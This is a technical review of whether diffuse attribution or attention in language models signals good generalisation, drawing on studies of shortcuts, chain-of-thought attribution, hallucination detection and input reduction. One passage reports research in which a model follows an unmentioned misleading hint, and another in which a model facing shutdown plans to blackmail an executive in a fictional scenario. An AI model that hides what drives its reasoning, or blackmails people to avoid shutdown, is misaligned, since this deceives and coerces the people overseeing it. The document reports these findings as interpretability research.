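| Two layers, two heads, 50% | no such runs | 0.078 (30) |

The first three rows are about the best evidence available that diffuse attention is a good sign. The one-layer, one-head models put nearly all their attention on the largest number and never generalised. The two-layer, two-head models that generalised put 0.224 of their attention on it, close to the 0.2 it would get if attention were split equally among five numbers.

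Part of the gap between 0.987 and 0.224 could come from averaging across heads. A two-layer model with two heads per layer has four heads, and if one put all its attention on the largest number and the other three put none there, the average would be 0.25. Comparing 0.224 with 0.623 is fairer, because those runs had the same architecture and training data.

### Low attention and no generalisation

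In the last two rows, by contrast, lower attention on the largest number went with failure to generalise. With balanced data, the two-layer, two-head models put only 0.078 of their attention on the largest number, and none of the 30 generalised. They had learned neither the shortcut nor addition. In the one-layer, one-head models with balanced data, the runs that generalised put more attention on the largest number than those that failed. This makes sense if the largest number's fair share is about 0.2, since the failed runs gave it much less than that.

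Suppose an analyst has all 60 two-layer, two-head models from the 50% and 90% settings, without knowing which setting each came from. Of these, 23 generalised, or 38%. If every run is close to its group's average, 53 models have low attention on the largest number, and 23 of those generalised, or 43%. So a model with low attention on the largest number is only slightly more likely to have generalised than one picked at random, although within the 90% setting low attention is a good guide to which runs generalised.

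A head that puts little attention on one token can also concentrate the rest on another, so the published figures fit almost any degree of spread. If the sequence has seven tokens, including its start and end markers, a head with 0.078 on the largest number has 0.922 left for the other six. The normalised entropy is 0.99 if that remainder is shared equally and 0.14 if it all goes to the start marker. For a head with 0.224 on the largest number, the values are 0.99 and 0.27.

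In another version of the task, the shortcut was the parity of the first number. Only two of 30 one-layer, one-head models generalised at 90% agreement, and the others seem to have relied mostly on the shortcut. Their average attention on the first position never rose above 0.10. Chou and Hoang suggest that these models encode the shortcut in their embeddings rather than concentrating attention on that position. But switching off attention raised accuracy by 42 percentage points on sequences that contradict the shortcut, so attention must have carried at least part of the shortcut. This could happen if a small attention weight fell on a long value vector, the reverse of an attention sink. In the two-layer, two-head models, attention on the first position peaked at 0.67 and had fallen to 0.31 when the models generalised.

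Chou and Hoang acknowledge the weaknesses of their attention measurement. Each figure in the table comes from a single sequence, although they used the same sequence for every run. They measured attention at the end of training, by which time some models that had generalised earlier had regressed. They did not force attention away from the largest number to test whether a model would then generalise, so they show only an association between attention and generalisation.

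A second layer doesn't always help either. When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head models generalised in all ten runs, even with balanced data. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, one-layer, one-head models reached 50% and no two-layer model exceeded 27%.

### When only a few digits matter

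*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies almost the same problem, but with most of the tokens irrelevant. The transformers received a row of zeros and ones and had to give the parity of the digits in a few secret positions, which stayed the same in every example. The formula above gives a normalised entropy of 0.32 if 3 of 30 digits matter, and 0.60 if 6 of 20 do.

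Here successful models had concentrated attention. With 3 secret positions out of 30, accuracy jumped as attention entropy fell. With 6 out of 20, a four-layer model trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 examples reached perfect accuracy on new data after the entropy of its attention heads dropped. The same model trained on a million examples never learned the task, and its entropy stayed high. In the successful run, entropy began falling while accuracy was still flat, so the sharper attention wasn't merely a by-product of getting the answers right. However, Wen and colleagues did not change the attention directly.

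An analyst who had learned from the sum task that concentrated attention is a sign of a shortcut would therefore reject the models that worked here. Both tasks are about parity, but they differ in how many tokens affect the answer.

The right amount of spread also changes when the model writes out intermediate steps. For example, if the digits are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the model first copies the 0 from position 1. It then combines this with the 1 from position 2 and writes 1, for odd. It combines that result with the 1 from position 4 and writes 0, for even. Each step needs at most two tokens, the previous result and one new digit.

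With these steps in the training data, a transformer with one layer and one head learned tasks in which all 100 digits count. Without them, it ran out of training examples before learning a task in which four digits count. In the 100-digit task, the answer depends equally on every digit, so attribution over the original digits should have a normalised entropy of 1. Halfway through the written steps, about 150 tokens come before the next one and only two of them matter, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.14. Both values are correct for the same model on the same problem. The choice between them depends on whether a model's own earlier tokens can receive attribution, which is the question Nguyen raised.

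Wen and colleagues also looked for this effect in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Attention entropy in the language model Qwen2-7B was lower when it read a problem with a worked solution than when it read the problem with only the answer. Part of this difference may arise because the measure takes the lowest value at any position in the text, and a longer text has more chances to include a very low one. Their other comparison avoids this problem because it used the same worked solutions for two models. A version of Qwen2-7B specialised in maths had lower entropy on them than the original did. Neither comparison shows that lower entropy goes with more correct answers.

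### Attribution between steps of reasoning

Recent reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much each part of such a text depends on the parts before it. They split the prompt into sentences or lines and the model's output into paragraphs, merging paragraphs where necessary to keep the reasoning to at most 100 steps. They then deleted one unit at a time (the default setting), ran the model over the remaining text without generating anything new, and recorded the average log probability of each later unit. They fitted a linear model to these results, much as LIME does. With single deletions, each score is the drop in a later unit's average log probability when an earlier unit is deleted. Like other leave-one-out scores, it can miss redundant units, and reasoning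 models often repeat themselves.

To check the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the top-ranked fifth of the earlier units step by step and measured how quickly the later text became less probable. Their method beat the closest alternative in nearly every comparison, by 3% to 19% on GSM8K. The test probably favours their method because both use the same kind of deletion.

They computed the normalised entropy of each unit's scores for four open models and five datasets. Entropy was generally highest for a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, followed by the ordinary Qwen3-8B. These two models also had the lowest average scores, and the DeepSeek version wrote the longest chains of thought. Small scores on many units can raise normalised entropy by themselves, so the length of the chains may explain some of the difference.

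How entropy changed within an output depended on the task. It started high and soon dropped on two sets of maths problems and one of logic puzzles, but not on two sets of exam questions from various fields. In most cases it then stayed level or rose slowly, and it fell sharply at the end. On the logic puzzles it peaked just before this fall. The final drop would be expected if the answer mostly restates a recent result. The right amount of spread therefore varies even within one successful solution.

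Wei and colleagues did not test whether entropy differed between right and wrong answers, leaving this to future work. Comparing answers across different problems could mislead, because harder problems tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors. A better test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses a different entropy, which measures how unsure a model is about its final answer after each step.

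### A few influential sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, collected solutions of this kind for another purpose, to find the sentences that steer a chain of thought. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The average solution had 144 sentences. For each sentence $S$, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers $A$:

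$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{a different sentence})\,\big\|\,p(A \mid S)\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the answers have the same distribution in both cases. Only continuations in which the replacement had another meaning counted as "a different sentence".

Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked towards an answer of 20, since each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary ones, and its expected accuracy fell steadily over seven sentences. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. This method leads to the correct answer, 19, because the first of the 20 binary digits is a zero and isn't counted.

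Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, again mostly plans, second thoughts and checks. Switching off 512 of these heads, out of the model's 1,920, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. In such heads, the sentences that received the most attention got 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the model it was built from. A second reasoning model showed no such difference, so the evidence that learning to reason concentrates attention is mixed.

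Influence in a good chain of thought can therefore be quite concentrated. But the choice of problems favours this result. If a model always solves a problem, no sentence can change the answer much, so turning points should appear in problems with uncertain outcomes. The measures also agree only loosely about which sentences matter, with an average correlation of 0.22 between attention from these heads and a sentence's measured effect on later ones. And a turning point can lead to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

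Later work by the same group shows how a shortcut can look diffuse in a chain of thought. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of each chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish 100 times from each point.

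The model chose the hinted answer more often as more sentences were copied, and the rise was usually gradual. No single sentence had to contain an obvious mistake. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, and that word often introduces a correction. An analyst who attributed the answer to the reasoning alone would see influence spread over many sensible-looking sentences, even though the error came from one sentence in the prompt.

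Concentrated influence can also be mistaken for diffuse influence, because a model may write an idea again after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues also studied a fictional scenario in which a model faces shutdown and finds compromising emails about an executive. With the importance measure from *Thought Anchors*, all kinds of sentence in the model's reasoning mattered about equally. When they counted only continuations in which the removed idea never came back, sentences in which the model planned blackmail mattered more than the others.

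### Memorised phrases in reasoning steps

A reasoning step that depends on only a few tokens may depend on the wrong ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for steps in which a model continues a familiar phrase instead of working out the answer. They used OLMo 2, a model whose training text is searchable. For each token, they checked whether the more probable of the model's top 20 candidates were also more frequent in the training text after the same preceding words. A high correlation suggests local memorisation. Two similar scores measure how often the candidates occur together with influential words from the prompt or from earlier in the answer.

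In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appears in a list of fruit and incorrectly answered "appearing 5 times". For "5", the local score was 0.81 and the prompt score was 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the model seems to have completed it without counting.

Li and colleagues also made unusual versions of four tasks, for example by writing numbers in binary or using rarer fruit. The table gives the model's accuracy and the share of wrong tokens for which local memorisation had the highest of the three scores.

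| Task | Accuracy, usual version | Accuracy, unusual version | Local share, usual version | Local share, unusual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 82% | 26% | 67% | 47% |
| Calculating a formula | 90% | 39% | 52% | 44% |
| Counting | 43% | 19% | 52% | 66% |
| Capitalising titles | 27% | 53% | 65% | 65% |

On the two maths tasks, the share of errors attributed to local memorisation fell when the problems became unusual. Li and colleagues suggest the model may be trying to use more of the context. But accuracy also fell sharply. If each wrong answer has about one wrong token, local memorisation accounted for errors in 12% of the usual word problems and 35% of the unusual ones, and its share fell only because other errors grew even faster.

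These shares also need a comparison with correct tokens, since the preceding words may be the strongest influence on most tokens, right or wrong. Li and colleagues compare correct and incorrect steps using the highest of the three scores. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores on the usual versions, probably because a familiar pattern often fits a familiar problem, while incorrect steps had higher scores on the unusual versions. A model can thus rely on the same remembered phrase in both cases, and whether this helps depends on how closely the new problem resembles the training text.

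## Whether spread predicts accuracy on changed data, and which tests answer directly

Spread could be a useful predictor of accuracy on changed data on average, even though the right amount varies from task to task. To test this, researchers would need to measure attribution spread and accuracy on a shifted test set across a group of models. No published study seems to have done this for language models. The closest studies either compare spread between a model's right and wrong answers or relate some other property of attribution scores to behaviour on changed data.

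### Attribution entropy and wrong answers

Contrary to the usual inference, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, expected attribution to be more diffuse when a model hallucinates, or gives a false answer. They expected a model that knows the answer to rely on a few words, such as "Germany" in a question about its capital. One pair of examples fits this well. When Falcon-40B correctly placed the town of Sliema on Malta, its attribution was concentrated on "town" and "island". When it wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the hero who became guardian of Scotland in 1297, its attribution was far more spread out.

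The full results are mixed. Snyder and colleagues applied integrated gradients to six open models answering trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. Wrong answers had slightly higher attribution entropy than correct ones on the trivia questions, but slightly lower entropy on the three single-topic sets.

They also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the full list of scores. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, ranged from 0.34 to 0.68 over the 24 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Classifiers trained on attention values did much better, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.81.

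This failure is partly because Snyder and colleagues attributed only the first output token, which was a line break in 96% of answers. The scores therefore mostly explain why the model started a new line, rather than why it wrote "Malta". However, combining all the output tokens brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests. *DioR* (2025) reports noticeable differences between hallucinated and correct answers in LLaMA-2-7B, using plots that include attribution entropy. But results from one model can't establish a general direction when the sign of the relationship between spread and accuracy changes between question sets.

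Attention weights show a clearer pattern, and it contradicts the idea that diffuse is good. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, computed for each head and position

$$1 - \sum_j a_j^2$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$. The value is 0 when one token has all the attention and approaches 1 as attention evens out. It also measures how easily the weights would move if the logits behind them changed, so Ostmeier and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that training has settled the head. Over five models and five datasets, higher averages went with wrong answers, with a mean AUROC of 0.736. The figure was 0.879 on maths problems and 0.632 on fact-checking.

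Length may explain some of this, since harder problems tend to produce both longer answers and more errors, and right and wrong answers aren't matched for length in the main results. The signal was strongest, at 0.80 to 0.82, in models that write out their reasoning, and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't. We would expect this pattern if length contributed to the signal.

### Moving models to unfamiliar data

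Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one of six review datasets and tested it on that dataset and two others. They measured sufficiency with the top-scoring 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Sufficiency is high when a few tokens are enough to keep the prediction, so it is also a rough measure of concentration.

Sufficiency often rose on unfamiliar data, though Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected it to fall. For the model trained on Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on the film reviews in SST. But the score for randomly picked tokens also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's advantage over them shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. They therefore recommend always reporting a random baseline.

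Concentration, measured by subtracting the score for random tokens from the best method's score, did not track the loss of accuracy. F1 was lower on the unfamiliar data in all twelve transfers, while this difference rose in six, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

The same study includes models that have to use fewer words. In HardKuma, one network selects words from the review and a second classifies it from those words alone. The version trained on IMDB kept 2% of the words in IMDB reviews. The table compares the average F1 of HardKuma with that of a similar network that reads the full text.

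| Test data | Full text | Selected words only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 78.0 | 75.4 | −2.6 |
| Other datasets | 63.0 | 60.8 | −2.2 |

Restricting the words reduced accuracy by about as much on familiar data as on unfamiliar data, so it didn't change how well the models coped with the shift. The comparison is imperfect because the network that selects the words processes the whole review, so its selection can depend on words it then drops.

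Theory gives some reason to expect concentrated models to generalise better. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove that rules depending on few features carry over to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the rule uses. This condition is strict. If praise and a high rating always occur together in the training reviews, a test set that separates them lacks the required overlap, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model that has learned the rating will generalise to it.

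### Ranking models by their attributions

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) came closest to the missing study in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. They prepared groups of models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data but different accuracy on the shifted datasets HANS and PAWS, mostly by mixing varying amounts of the shifted data into training. They then used attribution on ten shifted examples to predict which of two models would do better on the whole shifted set. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

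| Basis of the prediction | PAWS | HANS, subsequence rule | HANS, constituent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Best attribution measure | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Difference between the two sentences' top scores | 65.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| Random guess | 50.7 | 51.4 | 49.6 |

The best measures were based on words that the researchers already knew to be important. For PAWS, these were the words that swap places between the two sentences, and for the constituent rule they were words such as "unless". None of these measures measured spread. Labelling ten examples and counting the errors did nearly as well, and it doesn't require knowing the shortcut.

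Attribution was less reliable for comparing different kinds of model. On PAWS, a measure based on the words shared by both sentences almost always ranked RoBERTa above ELECTRA, another pretrained model. ELECTRA had 80.5% accuracy, so this ranking was right for a version of RoBERTa with 82.9% accuracy but wrong for one with 69.7%. The measure reflected the models' architecture rather than their accuracy, and spread could easily do the same.

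### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual edits allow a comparison one question at a time. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) asked a RoBERTa model whether two films were both documentaries. It answered yes, and integrated gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary" in the text, as if the model had compared them. But when the researchers changed either or both to "romance", the model still answered yes.

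Ye and colleagues repeated this with 50 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they added up the attribution on the words to be edited and predicted that the answer would change if the total exceeded a threshold. LIME, SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and integrated gradients were each right 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. A method that scores pairs of tokens reached 84%. The methods' accuracies are somewhat inflated because the thresholds were chosen to fit the same questions.

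A second experiment tested something closer to concentration. It used questions with two linked parts, such as one asking what the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be in 1992. A model can ignore the part about Schmeichel's father and look for anyone who won a vote in 1992. Ye and colleagues measured what share of the question's attribution fell on the part this shortcut uses. A higher share predicted that an added sentence about another player would mislead the model. Predictions from the three single-token methods were correct 72% to 76% of the time, against a baseline of 56%.

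Concentration therefore did help to predict failure in this case, but only because the researchers specified where it had to fall.

### Words that a model neither uses nor expects

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use low scores as evidence about a model's training. Their score compares the probability of the response $r$ given the whole prompt $p$ with its probability when token $i$ is unknown:

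$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

The denominator is the average probability of the response when each token in the vocabulary is placed at position $i$, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that token there. Suppose two words are equally likely at that position, and the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original word and 0.2 with the other. The denominator is then 0.4 and the score is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. A negative score means that the response would be more probable with a typical replacement.

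Shilpika and colleagues also compute a contextual entropy for each position, which measures how many different tokens would fit there given the rest of the prompt. It doesn't measure how attribution spreads across the prompt. If a token has a near-zero score and low contextual entropy, the rest of the prompt already implies it. If the score is near zero but the contextual entropy is high, the token was hard to guess but made no difference to the response. They call this a noise token, and they interpret many of them as a sign that the model has not learned the distribution of its training text well.

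Attribution looks concentrated whether a model ignores redundant words or informative ones, because the ignored tokens get low scores. Spread alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but adding contextual entropy might.

However, the evidence is thin. The study tested eight small models on seven prompts. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had high contextual entropy and near-zero scores, while the newer models mostly had low entropy. The two groups differ in many ways besides training quality, and the study didn't measure accuracy on shifted data.

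A good model should also produce some noise tokens. One of the prompts describes a hiker who packs a warm jacket and later feels "a sense of" something at the top of a mountain. Replacing the jacket with a blanket or a hat would do little to change the next word. The number of noise tokens therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied how few words a model needs to keep its answer in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their method, input reduction, deletes the word with the lowest attribution score, recomputes the scores, and repeats while the answer stays the same. To find the shortest fragments, they also tried deleting other low-scoring words at each step.

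For a paragraph on Nikola Tesla, the method reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". Given that word and the full paragraph, the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could not use such fragments as the model did, and their F1 fell from 81% to 32% when they saw the reduced questions in this task.

Feng and colleagues then retrained the models to be uncertain about the fragments. The table gives the average length of the shortest fragment and the accuracy on unreduced examples.

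| Task | Words left, before | Words left, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Natural language inference | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Questions about an image | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.6% | 61.5% |

The number of words needed to sustain an answer more than doubled in the first task, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports no improvement in accuracy on changed data for question answering. By contrast, the DBR method of Li and colleagues, which trained models to keep their answers when the top three words were missing, did improve accuracy on HANS. In these experiments, accuracy on changed data improved only when models were trained to depend less on any few words, which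 is different from making them need more words.

A short fragment also doesn't prove that the model used only those words in the full text. Importance scores can change sharply after each deletion, and in one question "advertisement" fell from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. Ordinary training doesn't teach models to lower their confidence on a one-word question like "did". Input reduction shows that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has understood the question, but it doesn't show how the model normally arrives at an answer.

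### One review in four tests

Suppose a simplified version of classifier B starts with log-odds of zero, where both labels are equally likely. It adds 1 for every word of praise and subtracts 1 for every word of criticism. It also adds 1 if the first number in a rating is above 5 and subtracts 1 if that number is below 5. It ignores everything else, including "not". The review is "The acting was outstanding, the music impressed me and the film was fun. 7 out of 10."

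B's log-odds for "positive" are 4, a probability of 0.98. The three words of praise each get a quarter of the attribution, and so does the rating, which is counted as one unit. A model that handled negation correctly could have exactly the same attribution scores on this review.

| Test | What B reads | Probability of "positive" | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted test set | The same praise, followed by "3 out of 4" | 0.88 | positive |
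| Counterfactual edit | "Not outstanding", "never impressed me", "not fun", "3 out of 10" | 0.88 | negative |
| Keeping the top 4 units | "outstanding impressed fun 7 out of 10" | 0.98 | positive |
| Deleting the top 4 units | The remaining words | 0.50 | unclear |
| Input reduction | "fun" | 0.73 | positive |

The shifted test set uses a different rating scale, so a classifier that relied on the rating alone would get this review wrong. B gets it right because it has enough other evidence. A shifted test set reveals only the shortcuts its designers thought of, and this one has no negated praise. HANS is limited in the same way.

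Only the counterfactual edit reveals B's weakness, because it reverses the right answer while keeping the words that B counts. A weaker edit could fail to reveal it. If the edit made only the acting "not outstanding", the review would still be mostly favourable, and B would correctly call it positive.

Keeping only the top four units, or deleting them, confirms that B uses them. But it can't show whether B would respond to "not", because the original review doesn't contain that word. A real model's response to the unnatural text these edits produce could also be misleading.

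Input reduction ends with "fun", which a person would also take as praise. If it had ended with "was" and the model had still predicted with a probability of 0.9, the analyst would have had good reason to worry. B passes because its individual cues are sensible and its fault is in how it combines them, which a single word can't show.

Researchers can also intervene inside a model, as Eshuijs and colleagues did when they switched off the heads that carried a shortcut. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal features to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on changed data. Features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted this better than features chosen without regard to that role. Finding causal features takes more work than computing an entropy, but the result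 supports testing what a model's parts do before using them to predict its behaviour.

### A study that would decide the matter

The missing study would need tasks that depend on few words and tasks that depend on many. Each task would need some training sets with a one-word shortcut and others with a shortcut spread over many words. If attribution spread only reflects how many words a model uses, its relation to accuracy on shifted data should differ across these four combinations.

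| Task | One-word shortcut | Diffuse shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule needs few words | little relation | more spread, worse generalisation |
| Correct rule needs many words | more spread, better generalisation | little relation |

Inferring generalisation from diffuse attribution would be justified only if spread and accuracy on changed data were positively related in more than the bottom-left cell. If the table is right, a study limited to long reviews with planted one-word cues would seem to confirm the inference, while a study of retrieval from long texts with a diffuse shortcut would seem to refute it.

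For each combination, researchers would train many models with different random seeds and different strengths of shortcut, and keep those with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. About 85 models per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, which is weak enough to explain only 9% of the variation. They would compute normalised entropy, $H$, on the same ordinary texts for every model, using several attribution methods and the same units throughout. The central analysis would be a regression:

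$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}} + \beta_2 H + \text{error}$$

Spread carries useful information if $\beta_2$ is positive in all four combinations and for every attribution method, and if $H$ improves predictions for models left out of the fit. If the sign of $\beta_2$ instead follows the table, an analyst would have to know how many words the task needs and what kind of shortcut to expect in order to interpret $H$. The distance between $H$ and its value for the correct rule, $\ln k/\ln n$, might then be a better predictor, which the study could also test.

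Researchers should fit the regression separately for each architecture, given the RoBERTa and ELECTRA results. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) gives another reason. It tests whether the stability of a model's output under small changes to the text predicts accuracy in new domains. In an analysis across test datasets, one version of the measure had a rank correlation with accuracy on sentiment of 0.57 for convolutional networks and 0.15 for RoBERTa. On natural language inference, the correlation was higher for RoBERTa (0.44) than for convolutional networks (0.23).

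Spread should also have to predict accuracy on the shifted data better than a simple baseline, the model's accuracy on ten labelled examples from that data. Singhal and colleagues found this baseline hard to improve on, even with attribution measures designed for the known shortcut. If spread can't improve on it, spread would be useful in practice only when nobody has any shifted examples to label.

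A reliable correlation wouldn't show that spread causes generalisation. To test that, researchers could train matched copies of each model with an added loss term that makes attribution more even or more concentrated. If spread changes but accuracy on the shifted test set doesn't, encouraging diffuse attribution in training wouldn't help, though spread could still be useful for choosing between models.
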